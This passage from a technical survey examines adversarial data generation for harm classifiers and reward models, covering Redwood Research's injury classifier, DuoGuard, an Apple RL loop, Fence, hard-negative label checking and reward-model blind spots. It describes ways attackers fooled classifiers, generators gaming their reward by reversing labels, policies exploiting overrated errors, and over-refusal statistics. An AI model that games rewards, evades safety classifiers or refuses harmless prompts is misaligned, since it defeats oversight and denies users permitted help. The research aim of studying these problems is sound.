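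### Four rounds of human-written hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran this loop for four rounds with 20 trained annotators. The first classifier learned from 468,928 entries in 11 existing datasets of hateful and toxic text. Annotators typed in new text to try to fool the classifier and saw its prediction immediately. Each round added about 10,000 entries.

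From the second round on, annotators created half of the entries by slightly editing another entry to reverse its label, for example by changing the target of an insult from a minority group to the local council. They made these edits without seeing the classifier's verdict, so an edited entry wasn't necessarily hard to classify.

Other annotators checked the labels. From the second round, three to five people reviewed each original entry that had fooled the classifier, one person reviewed each edit, and experts settled disputes. Agreement on the original entries was very high in the second round, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The labels were less certain in the third round, when annotators modelled their entries on real hateful posts and wrote more subtle abuse, and alpha fell to 0.55.

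In the first version of the paper, Vidgen and colleagues reported that the classifier's error rate on new entries fell from 72.1% in the first round to 35.8% in the last. Part of this drop may come from changes in the instructions. After the second round, the researchers banned reusing one sentence with different group names, which some annotators had been doing partly because it fooled the classifier so often. HateCheck, a separate test set, is better evidence because the annotators didn't write it. Accuracy on it rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth.

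The classifier also learned the habits of individual annotators. It did well on test entries by people who had also written training entries, but much worse on entries by people who hadn't. Vidgen and colleagues then took about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training entries.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to build a classifier that almost never misses harm. A language model added a sentence to fan fiction stories, and the classifier was meant to block any addition that introduced a new injury. The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training.

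Their first classifier missed only two injuries in a random sample of 100,033 continuations, so labellers would have to read about 50,000 to find one failure. The researchers therefore attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier failed to flag. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed. Finally, contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all the results.

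| Source of attack | Training examples | Share that people labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

All three methods aimed to produce injurious text, so these shares show how unreliable the intended labels were. Without the human labels, most of the paraphrases would have been wrongly labelled injurious in the training data. Some of the originals weren't injurious either, so GPT-3's paraphrasing may not account for all of these errors. A current language model would probably preserve the meaning better. Human labels were also less certain on the adversarial test examples, where two labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% on the random ones.

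Training on the attacks roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44 (plausibly anywhere from 31 to 67). With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26. Performance on ordinary text hardly changed. Each classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the random sample and raised false alarms on about a quarter of the harmless continuations. A story generator can write another sentence after a false alarm, but a chatbot that blocked a quarter of harmless requests would be of little use.

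The final classifier still failed badly in some cases. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character plainly dies, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. In a retrospective later in 2022, Redwood Research concluded that the classifier was not robust and that its original announcement had been too positive.

The retrospective gives several likely reasons. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they favoured borderline injuries and the classifier rarely trained on blatant ones. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors repeated a simple tactic that worked. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the attacks, in which case the longer attack times overstate its robustness to other kinds of failure.

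The classifier didn't learn even those attacks well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled as harmless more than 99% of the held-out examples from the tool, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. Redwood Research attributes this to the model's small size (304 million parameters).

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker. They had no automatic way to label its text, so they rewarded the model when two classifiers disagreed about that text, much as Adv-RM later did with reward models. The classifiers often disagreed because one flagged harmless text rather than because the other missed harmful text, and the generated text lacked variety.

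### DuoGuard's generator and classifier

DuoGuard replaces the human attackers with a generator that writes in English, French, German and Spanish. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from about two million labelled examples, 81% of them in English. The generator, an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training, takes one of these examples as a seed and writes eight new ones in a chosen language, each meant to have the same label as the seed.

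Let $c$ be the seed's label, $\tilde x$ the new text and $p_\phi(c\mid\tilde x)$ the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. In theory, the classifier with parameters $\phi$ minimises its loss on the current generator's text:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g_t}\big[-\log p_\phi(c\mid\tilde x)\big]$$

The generator $g$ maximises the usual RLHF objective, with that loss as its reward and $g_0$ as its starting version:

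$$g_{t+1}=\arg\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g}\big[-\log p_{\phi_t}(c\mid\tilde x)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,g_0)$$

The solution to the generator's problem is

$$g_{t+1}(\tilde x\mid x,c)\;\propto\;g_0(\tilde x\mid x,c)\;p_{\phi_t}(c\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\lambda}$$

where $x$ is the seed text. If $\lambda=1$, a text whose label gets a probability of 0.1 receives nine times the extra weight of one whose label gets 0.9. A smaller $\lambda$ increases this preference for errors.

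In practice, the classifier trains from scratch each round on the seed data and all the generated examples that earlier versions got wrong. The generator trains with DPO on pairs in which the classifier got the preferred text wrong and usually got the rejected text right.

Two measures help keep the labels correct. The generator gets different instructions for harmful and harmless seeds, and its original version rates each new text for harm from 1 to 5. The developers keep texts rated 1 or 2 for harmless seeds and 3 or more for harmful ones. If the classifier mislabels every text with a suitable rating, a text with the wrong rating can be used as the rejected one, which teaches the generator not to change the label. These measures depend on the judgement of the generator's original version, and Deng and colleagues don't report how often people would agree with its ratings.

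### What the convergence theorem requires

Deng and colleagues prove that their idealised game has an equilibrium and that the updates converge to it at a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per cycle. The proof assumes a finite number of possible texts and exact best responses from both models. It also needs

$$\frac{4}{\lambda\,\alpha\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\lambda}}<1$$

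Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the classifier may give either label, $\alpha$ is the lowest overall probability with which the generator may produce any text, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the sum that normalises the generator's distribution.

The paper notes that a large enough $\lambda$ satisfies this condition, but the value has to be enormous. With two labels, $\gamma$ is at most 1/2. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ is at most $1/N$, because the probabilities add up to one. The normalising sum is an average of terms no larger than $\gamma^{-1/\lambda}$, so $\delta\gamma^{1/\lambda}$ is at most 1. The condition therefore requires

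$$\lambda>8N$$

Even with only 1,000 possible texts, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 8,000, and the penalty would then be so strong that the generator would hardly move from its starting version. The experiments used $\lambda=0.01$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the real loop converges. It might still converge, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

An equilibrium wouldn't guarantee an accurate classifier either. The classifier's best response is to reproduce the labels that come with the generated text. If the generator turns a harmful seed into harmless text that keeps the seed's label, the classifier will learn to flag that text.

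### DuoGuard's results by language

The table gives average F1 scores on six benchmarks. DuoGuard's individual German scores average 71.9%, so the paper's summary appears to have swapped its French and German averages. The table switches them back.

| Classifier | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 73.9% | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 45.2% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
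| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 43.1% | 37.4% | 37.0% | 36.8% |

The first round of generated data substantially improved scores in all three non-English languages, especially Spanish and German. After the second round, scores in all four languages were close. But English made up only 13% of the examples generated in the first round, while German made up 35%, up from 4.5% in the seed data. Deng and colleagues don't compare the loop with training on the same amount of text from an untrained generator, so having more German and Spanish text could account for much of the gain.

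The six benchmarks come from outside the loop, but two of them, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, are not independent of the training data because the seed data includes their training portions. On the English versions of those two, DuoGuard beat the much larger 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by about 16 points. Among the other four, it led by 43 points on RTP-LX and 8 on XSafety, but trailed by 6 on XSTest and 8 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. All six are fixed collections of text, so they don't measure how well the finished classifier would resist a new attacker.

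### A reward for reversing the label

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., 2025) describes a similar loop at Apple for a 300-million-parameter classifier. The loop begins without reinforcement learning. The developers train the classifier, discard the 20% of training examples with the highest loss because many are probably mislabelled, and keep the remaining examples with above-average loss. They fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter generator on these examples, use it to write 10,000 more, and train the classifier on the new examples.

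The next stage trains the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward. The generator quickly began to write harmful text when asked for harmless prompts, and harmless text when asked for harmful ones, because the loss is computed against the requested label. Suppose the developers request a harmless prompt. A harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, with a harm probability of 0.70, receives a reward of $-\log 0.30=1.2$. An obviously harmful prompt with a probability of 0.99 receives $-\log 0.01=4.6$, although the classifier is right about it. If the classifier improves and gives that prompt 0.999, the reward rises to 6.9.

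DuoGuard's generator has the same incentive, but DuoGuard's harm ratings counteract it. Ilin and colleagues include no such check in their reward. They describe other ways to clean synthetic data, including a majority vote by several language models, but none of these affects the generator's reward.

The table shows the results on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot prompts. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds.

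| Classifier's training | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data only | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| With text from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2% | 78.3% |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 77.6% |
| After two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 69.4% |

Fine-tuning the generator helped the classifier rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but made the default threshold less suitable, which would explain the lower F1. A new threshold might have prevented the drop. Reinforcement learning did not further improve either measure, and the second round made both clearly worse. Ilin and colleagues also found that less constrained forms of reinforcement learning made the generator collapse into repetitive nonsense.

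The fine-tuned generator's text raised F1 by 2 to 3.5 points on three other benchmarks. Of these, WildGuard had contributed training data, and HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier can score better on it just by flagging more. OpenAI's moderation benchmark is therefore the best test of generalisation. F1 there rose only from 59.5% to 61.5%, compared with 81.4% for an earlier classifier.

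### A critic that checks for realism

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a method from JPMorgan Chase, is designed to produce synthetic examples that resemble what customers type. A generator writes queries that break a company's rules for its chatbot. A second language model, the critic, receives one real and one synthetic query, predicts which is which and explains why. A third model then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the features that gave the synthetic queries away. None of the models' weights change.

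This loop tries to remove a shortcut rather than find the classifier's errors. All the real queries in the training data are harmless and all the synthetic ones break the rules, so a classifier could reach a low loss just by recognising synthetic text. When the developers tried to improve the critic's prompt as well, this overlap between synthetic and harmful text made the critic gradually switch from detecting synthetic text to detecting harmful text, so they kept its prompt fixed.

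The generator's instructions contain the company's rules, but the critic doesn't check whether a query breaks them. The generator may therefore produce harmless queries, because the real queries are all harmless and imitating them is an easy way to make synthetic queries look real.

The tests used only real queries that people had labelled. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

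| Task and training data | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, one pass of the generator | 0.86 | 92% |
| Prompt injection, complete loop | 0.92 | 95% |
| Off-topic queries, one pass | 0.45 | 73% |
| Off-topic queries, complete loop | 0.66 | 76% |

The loop helped on both tasks, but the off-topic classifier remained weak. Of its 200 test queries, 154 were acceptable, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 77% accurate. The gain of three percentage points is only about six queries. Lakara and colleagues don't report results after each round, so it is unclear how many rounds were useful.

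### Human and automated attackers

None of these studies compared people with a trained generator by having both attack the same classifier on equal budgets. Automated attackers produce more text for less labour. Redwood's contractors would have needed about 1,060 hours to write their 4,904 tool-assisted examples at 13 minutes each, although the real figure was probably lower because the classifier was easier to fool during data collection. One round of DuoGuard takes about 74 hours on a GPU cluster, mostly to generate text.

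Comparing the cost of each correctly labelled mistake would be fairer, but the studies of automated loops don't report enough to calculate it. Redwood's figures suggest that the choice of measure could make a large difference. GPT-3 supplied more than eight times as many examples as the contractors who worked without the tool, but only about four times as many that people labelled injurious.

Examples written by people weren't reliably more varied than those from generators. The hate speech annotators reused sentences and Redwood's contractors repeated tactics, much as trained generators repeat whatever earns a high reward. But people can respond to new instructions. After the ban on reused sentences, the hate speech annotators took ideas from real posts. Additional people also bring new habits, which matters because the hate speech classifier did much worse on text from unfamiliar annotators.

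Realism is harder to compare because the studies measure it only through its effect on the classifier. Fence's tests on real queries support making synthetic text more realistic, but they include no human-written attacks for comparison.

Redwood's software tool let contractors find failures 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as they could without it. The attacker's skill still mattered. Using the same tool, contractors mostly found failures involving ambiguous injuries, while a researcher wrote one with an unmistakable death.

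## Checking that a generated negative is really negative

The attacks written by Redwood Research's contractors and GPT-3 were all supposed to describe injuries, but the people who read them often judged that they didn't. Most developers can't pay people to read every generated negative, so they need another way to check the labels. Checking matters most for hard negatives, which are mislabelled more often than random ones.

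### How mining concentrates label errors

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate negatives. Ninety are bad answers, and ten are acceptable answers that nobody has marked as acceptable. If the developer uses all 100 as negatives, 10% are mislabelled. Suppose the developer instead keeps only the candidates that the current model scores above a cutoff. Acceptable answers tend to score well, so eight of the ten pass, but only four of the 90 bad ones do. Eight of the twelve remaining negatives, or 67%, are then mislabelled.

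The cutoff multiplies the odds that a negative is mislabelled by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{8/10}{4/90}=\frac{1}{9}\times 18=2$$

If a set of generated negatives contains eight acceptable answers and four bad ones, 67% of the set is mislabelled. A later check has to be very accurate to fix this. If it removes 90% of the acceptable answers and a quarter of the bad ones, an average of 0.8 acceptable and three bad answers remain, so 21% are still mislabelled. To get down to 5% while losing the same share of bad answers, the check would have to remove 98% of the acceptable ones.

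Reward models tolerate some of these errors because a rejected answer only has to be worse than the preferred one, but harm classifiers train on a separate label for each example, so every error gives them a wrong label.

### Evidence from search engines

Search developers measured this problem early. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever on MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing search questions and 8.8 million passages. Annotators had marked an average of only 1.1 passages per question as relevant. For 100 questions, the researchers read the highest-ranked unmarked passages and found that about 70% were relevant.

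They measured the retriever by the rank of the first relevant passage in its top ten results, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With random negatives it scored 33.3, and adding top-ranked passages as hard negatives lowered the score to 26.0. They then trained a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and passage together, and kept only the negatives it scored below 0.1. This filtering raised the retriever's score to 36.4.

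Unchecked negatives aren't always harmful, though. *Condenser* (2021) reports that negatives mined by its own retriever improved results without filtering, even for an ordinary BERT model. It suggests that a better retriever finds better negatives. According to the paper, checking with a cross-encoder takes thousands of times as much compute as mining.

Some methods avoid a separate check. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which selects moderately difficult negatives, ranked close to the marked passage. Liu and colleagues' Bayesian method weights each negative by the estimated probability that it is truly negative. But this estimate depends on the similarity score, so if the anchor is a dog, a wolf and another dog that look equally similar to it get the same weight, and separating them requires new information about the examples.

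*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang et al., 2025) used language models to check whether hard negatives were really negative. GPT-4o-mini compared each question's hard negatives with the passages marked as relevant, and GPT-4o rechecked the questions where GPT-4o-mini found a possible error. In MS MARCO, 67% of questions had at least one hard negative that GPT-4o labeled relevant (the paper's text gives 56%, but its counts give 67%). In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was 3%.

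The researchers then trained two retrievers on different versions of the data. The table gives nDCG@10, which scores how well the top ten results are ordered, from 0 to 100. The seven unfamiliar datasets are those least like the training data.

| Treatment of the detected errors | E5, all 16 test datasets | E5, seven unfamiliar ones | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, seven unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
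| Left as negatives | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Removed | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Relabelled as relevant | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Relabelling the errors worked best for both retrievers, while removing them helped one slightly and hurt the other. Much of the benefit came from the new positives, so developers who only delete suspicious negatives are unlikely to get all of it. *ARHN* (2026) relabels with openly available models, which makes the method practical for larger datasets.

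### Labels by construction

A pipeline can label a sample according to the instruction given to the generator, which takes no work beyond generating it. For example, if a developer asks a language model for an egg recipe with a dangerous mistake, the pipeline can mark any output as bad. But this mislabels every sample in which the model fails to do what the developer asked.

Such failures can be common. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, told Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 harmful political prompts so they could train on the refusals. WildGuard, an openly released guard model, detected no refusal in 19.88% of the responses. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced that share to 0.20%.

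When the check is imperfect, retrying until a response passes gives the least reliable labels to the prompts that need the most retries. Suppose the generator succeeds in only 5% of attempts at a difficult prompt, and the check passes every success but also 2% of the failures. About 28% of the responses that pass are then failures.

### Agreement between scorers

Developers can check a label with a second model, which takes little more than the compute to run it. Adv-RM relies on disagreement between two reward models about a bad answer, and West-of-N's optional filter relies on a single teacher's confidence. Other developers use a vote among several models. For Qwen3Guard, a family of harm classifiers, Qwen (2025) combined labels from several of its own language models, and the combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

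Having several scorers vote on a label is more useful when their errors are independent. Two scorers that each mislabel 10% of examples will both be wrong on 1% if their errors are unrelated, but on 10% if they make the same errors, in which case the second scorer adds nothing. Hard negatives are likely to be closer to the second case, because an example that misleads one model may also mislead a similar one. A high average F1 across all examples can hide these shared errors.

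### Exact checkers and wrong reasoning

A program can check a math answer against the known solution or run generated code on tests. This takes almost no computation, but somebody has to supply the solution or write the tests, and no such checker exists for most questions people ask chatbots.

Exact checkers still make mistakes. A strict comparison may reject "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2", which puts a correct solution among the negatives. APRM's checking program can also mark a correct step wrong. Tests may pass faulty code if none of them triggers the fault.

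Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps are a more serious problem. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. A checker that tests only the final answer passes this solution, so flawed reasoning that should have been a negative ends up on the preferred side.

A correct answer is more likely to lack sound reasoning when the problem is hard. Suppose a policy answers questions with four options and guesses whenever it can't find the solution. If it solves 60% of easy questions, lucky guesses add another 10%, so 14% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If it solves only 5% of hard questions, guesses add almost 24%, so 83% of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

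The opposite error affects steps in failed solutions. In PRM800K, most steps are correct although most solutions fail. If all solutions were equally long, about 69% of the steps in the failed ones would be correct, so labelling every step of a failed solution as wrong would mislabel most of them.

Continuing the solution several times from each step gives better labels, but a wrong step can still pass if the model notices the mistake and recovers. A formal proof checker verifies every step, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. For ordinary written solutions, developers need a person or a language model to read the steps.

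### Language model judges and people

A language model judge can check almost any kind of text. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that labels from such a judge often cost 10 to 100 times less than careful human ones. Because GPT-4o cost about eight times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, Thakur and colleagues sent it only the questions that GPT-4o-mini had flagged. GPT-4o cleared 17% of the flagged questions in MS MARCO and 58% in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several passages to answer. But GPT-4o never checked the questions that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly passed.

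Judges can confuse a related answer with a correct one. When a question asked whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted a passage about *Food & Wine*. On 670 pairs of questions and hard negatives, Cohen's kappa for agreement with people (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini. Relabelling still improved the retrievers, so a judge can be useful without being very accurate, at least when the original labels are as poor as MS MARCO's.

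Human annotators cost more and work slowly. Skywork's annotators took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at $0.10 to $0.70 each, and fewer than 20 of them produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Annotators also miss errors outside their expertise, particularly in mathematics and code.

Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

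| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who could use search engines and language models, so the comparison favours methods that combine the two. It measures how well each method reproduces those labels, some of which may be wrong.

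### Human checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of reward models that uses a small amount of human labelling to guide a much larger amount of automatic labelling. The developers collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. More than 99% contain prompts or responses written by language models. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Each round worked roughly as follows:

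1. The developers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it on pairs that people have verified.
2. They look for unverified pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Several language models label these new pairs, with up to eight similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. The new labels join the training data, and any new human labels join the test data.

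If the reward model assigns probability $p$ to the human label of a test pair, the number of similar pairs to look for is

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model ranks wrongly leads to eight new ones, a pair with $p=0.6$ to four, and a pair with $p=0.9$ to one. This is a form of hard example mining, but language models label most of the difficult pairs. People supply the labels that reveal the reward model's errors and the examples that guide the language models.

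The second stage curated the remaining pairs automatically. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In total, 26 million pairs remained after curation.

Liu and colleagues tested whether curation helped, using an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting dataset, whereas adding curated pairs steadily improved the scores. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

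In a separate test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points, so human labels helped even when people didn't read the new pairs.

The information and tools annotators had also mattered. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. This gain could be noise, because the three sets of pairs in this test had differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling. Giving annotators a description of what a good response needed raised the score to 72.1, and letting them use search engines and language models as well raised it to 74.2.

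The developers also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back. The best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. As in search, correcting wrong labels worked better than deleting them, although the extra pairs also made the dataset larger. They caution that they didn't verify the reversed pairs, some of which may be near ties.

These gains extended beyond benchmarks of fixed pairs to policy training. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, compared with 34.4 for one trained against Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model.

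### The circular filter in FakeHarm

Negatives for harm classifiers are especially hard to check because the most convenient tool for checking a benign lookalike is another harm classifier. FakeHarm, a dataset from López-Ávila and colleagues, illustrates the problem with 18 types of harmless prompts that use alarming words, such as "shoot" in competitive gaming or "targeted killing" in an international relations paper.

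A language model wrote 12,175 prompts, and WildGuard rejected 157 of them (1.3%) as harmful. Some may have been harmful, but the rest were false alarms, which are the prompts a dataset of benign lookalikes most needs. López-Ávila and colleagues don't report having people check which were harmful. WildGuard rejected about 6% of the prompts about statistics and of those in a journalistic or satirical style, but none of those about historical events, so the filter also changed the mix of subjects.

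The filter also removes the examples with the largest training weights. If WildGuard flags everything it scores above 0.5, the filtered set contains no harmless examples with a weight above 0.5 for WildGuard, so retraining WildGuard on that set would give it no examples of its own false alarms. A different classifier could still learn from the set, but not about the false alarms it shares with WildGuard.

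Such a filter can discard many useful examples. Suppose 120 of 12,000 generated prompts are harmful. A guard that catches 80% of harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones removes 96 harmful prompts and about 119 harmless ones. More than half of the discarded prompts are therefore valuable negatives, and the 24 harmful prompts that the guard misses stay in the data labeled as harmless.

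FakeHarm, which is meant to keep the chat model Qwen3-8B from refusing too much after safety training, has a second filter of the same kind. Qwen3-8B responded to each prompt, and the developers dropped another 63 prompts for which WildGuard couldn't confirm that the response complied. The final 11,955 prompts are therefore ones that Qwen3-8B already complied with, so they can preserve good behaviour but can't correct existing refusals.

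That was still useful, because the original model refused only 2% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Training on refusals alone could raise this rate to 74%, and adding FakeHarm reduced over-refusal. According to the paper's text, FakeHarm also reduced unsafe responses, but according to a figure caption, it increased them. WildGuard also classified the refusals in XSTest, so any errors in recognising refusals affect both the training data and the test.

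The simplest remedy is to have people read the prompts the guard rejects. Even at $0.70 each, the highest price Skywork paid for a pair, checking 157 prompts would cost about $110. Developers could then return any it rejected wrongly to the dataset as its hardest negatives.

### Cases on which people disagree

Some examples have no label that everyone would accept. A question about picking locks may be fine for a hobbyists' chatbot but not for one for schoolchildren. Among the pairs that Skywork's language models assessed, 20.0% were moderately controversial and 6.2% were highly controversial. In some pairs, both responses were requests for the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording.

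Skywork's annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. This is reasonable for a reward model, which doesn't have to distinguish equally good answers. Keeping such pairs can also do harm. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that mixing opposite preferences made reward models learn superficial features such as formatting. But a harm classifier has to decide about disputed prompts once it is in use, and if they are dropped from training, it has no examples of how to decide them.

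A soft label records the disagreement instead. If seven of ten annotators call a prompt harmful, its label becomes 0.7, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.7. For a reward model, a split among annotators limits the score gap in the same way as reversed labels. With a 7–3 split, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}=0.85$, whereas training on the majority vote would keep widening the gap. Good soft labels need several annotators per example, which multiplies the cost. A larger model's probability, which Anthropic used to train its probes, costs less, but it measures the model's uncertainty, which may differ from disagreement among people.

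Qwen3Guard adds a third class, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The classifier treats this class as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. To find controversial examples, Qwen split the training data into two halves. On each half it trained a strict and a loose model by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The two models labelled the other half, and Qwen marked an example as controversial if they disagreed on it. The Qwen3Guard report is inconsistent about which mixture made the strict model, but its earlier finding that more safe examples make a model more permissive implies that the strict model needs more unsafe examples.

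The table compares F1 scores on four prompt benchmarks for the version with 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6% | 86.0% | 81.3% |

Loose mode suits the first two benchmarks, whose labels are more permissive, and strict mode suits Aegis. A developer who knows which rule applies can choose the matching mode without retraining. But Qwen doesn't compare this with moving the two-class model's threshold, which might achieve much of the same gain.

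The third class also depends on disagreement between models, not between people. A fire investigator's question about accelerants is clearly harmless, but the strict model might flag it while the loose one passes it. The question would then enter the training data as controversial instead of as a hard negative, and the finished classifier would learn to block it in strict mode.

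## What self-generated negatives leave uncovered

A scorer can make serious mistakes even when every negative is labeled correctly, because training can't correct an error that the negatives never contain. These blind spots can arise when the generator almost never produces the error, when its judges make the same mistake as the scorer, or when it keeps repeating one successful trick.

### Errors that the generator almost never writes

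Suppose a policy makes a certain error in one response out of 100,000, and developers sample 10,000 responses to look for negatives. The probability that none of them contains the error is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$$

The developers would need to sample about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of drawing at least one example, and about ten million to collect 100 examples for training. A better judge wouldn't help, since it can only rank what the policy has written.

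RLHF makes responses more common when the reward model overrates them, so developers can't ignore the error just because it starts out this rare. The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ the penalty coefficient. If $\lambda=0.2$ and the error scores 2 points above all other responses, its probability relative to them grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its share of the policy's responses rises from 0.001% to about 18%. Real training reaches that share only if the policy writes the error and receives the reward for it, but a long run samples far more than 10,000 responses.

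Trained adversaries such as Adv-RM's generator search directly for responses that the reward model overrates. They still have to write an error before they can be rewarded for it, though rewards for milder versions can lead them to it. Some errors require knowledge that the generator lacks, which may be why APRM's process reward model still missed theorems used without their conditions.

### Errors that the judges share

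Suppose two reward models each overrate 100 of the same 1,000 bad responses, and 80 of these errors are the same. A developer who looks for the first model's errors by checking where the two models disagree can find at most 20 of the 100, because both models give high scores to the other 80.

Retraining could correct those 20, after which the search would find nothing more. The developer might conclude that the reward model is now robust, although it still makes 80% of its original errors. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked, but the attack would also fail if only shared errors were left. Their policies did train stably for much longer, so retraining fixed at least part of the problem.

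Adding a third reward model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first two. If the first two share 80 errors and the third makes 80% of them, it reveals 16 more and leaves 64 undetected. A person who recognises 90% of the shared errors would leave eight.

It is unclear how many errors reward models share in practice. Adv-RM's attacks rarely transferred from one reward model to another, but the method keeps only responses that a second reward model scores very low, so the comparison would have excluded any error that every model makes.

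### One exploit many times over

Reinforcement learning puts little pressure on a generator to find new errors while an old one still earns a high reward. Suppose three exploits are equally common at first and earn rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, an ideal generator produces the highest-reward exploit about 148 ($e^5$) times as often as the second. A set of 1,000 negatives would contain about 993 examples of the first exploit, seven of the second and probably none of the third, which would probably be missing even from a set of 10,000.

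The dataset grows tenfold here, but its variety hardly changes. This may be why adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made Adv-RM's policies worse. One way to increase variety is to retrain the scorer between rounds, because training it on the best exploit removes the reward for that exploit and the generator has to find another.

### Adversarial data and unfamiliar tests

The clearest controlled evidence on coverage comes from older experiments in which people wrote the difficult examples. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with or without trying to fool a model. Workers in the adversarial groups saw a model's answer to each question and received a bonus when it was wrong. The researchers then trained new models on equal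 numbers of questions about the same passages.

The table gives results for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. Each figure is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | All questions meant to fool BERT | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
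| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
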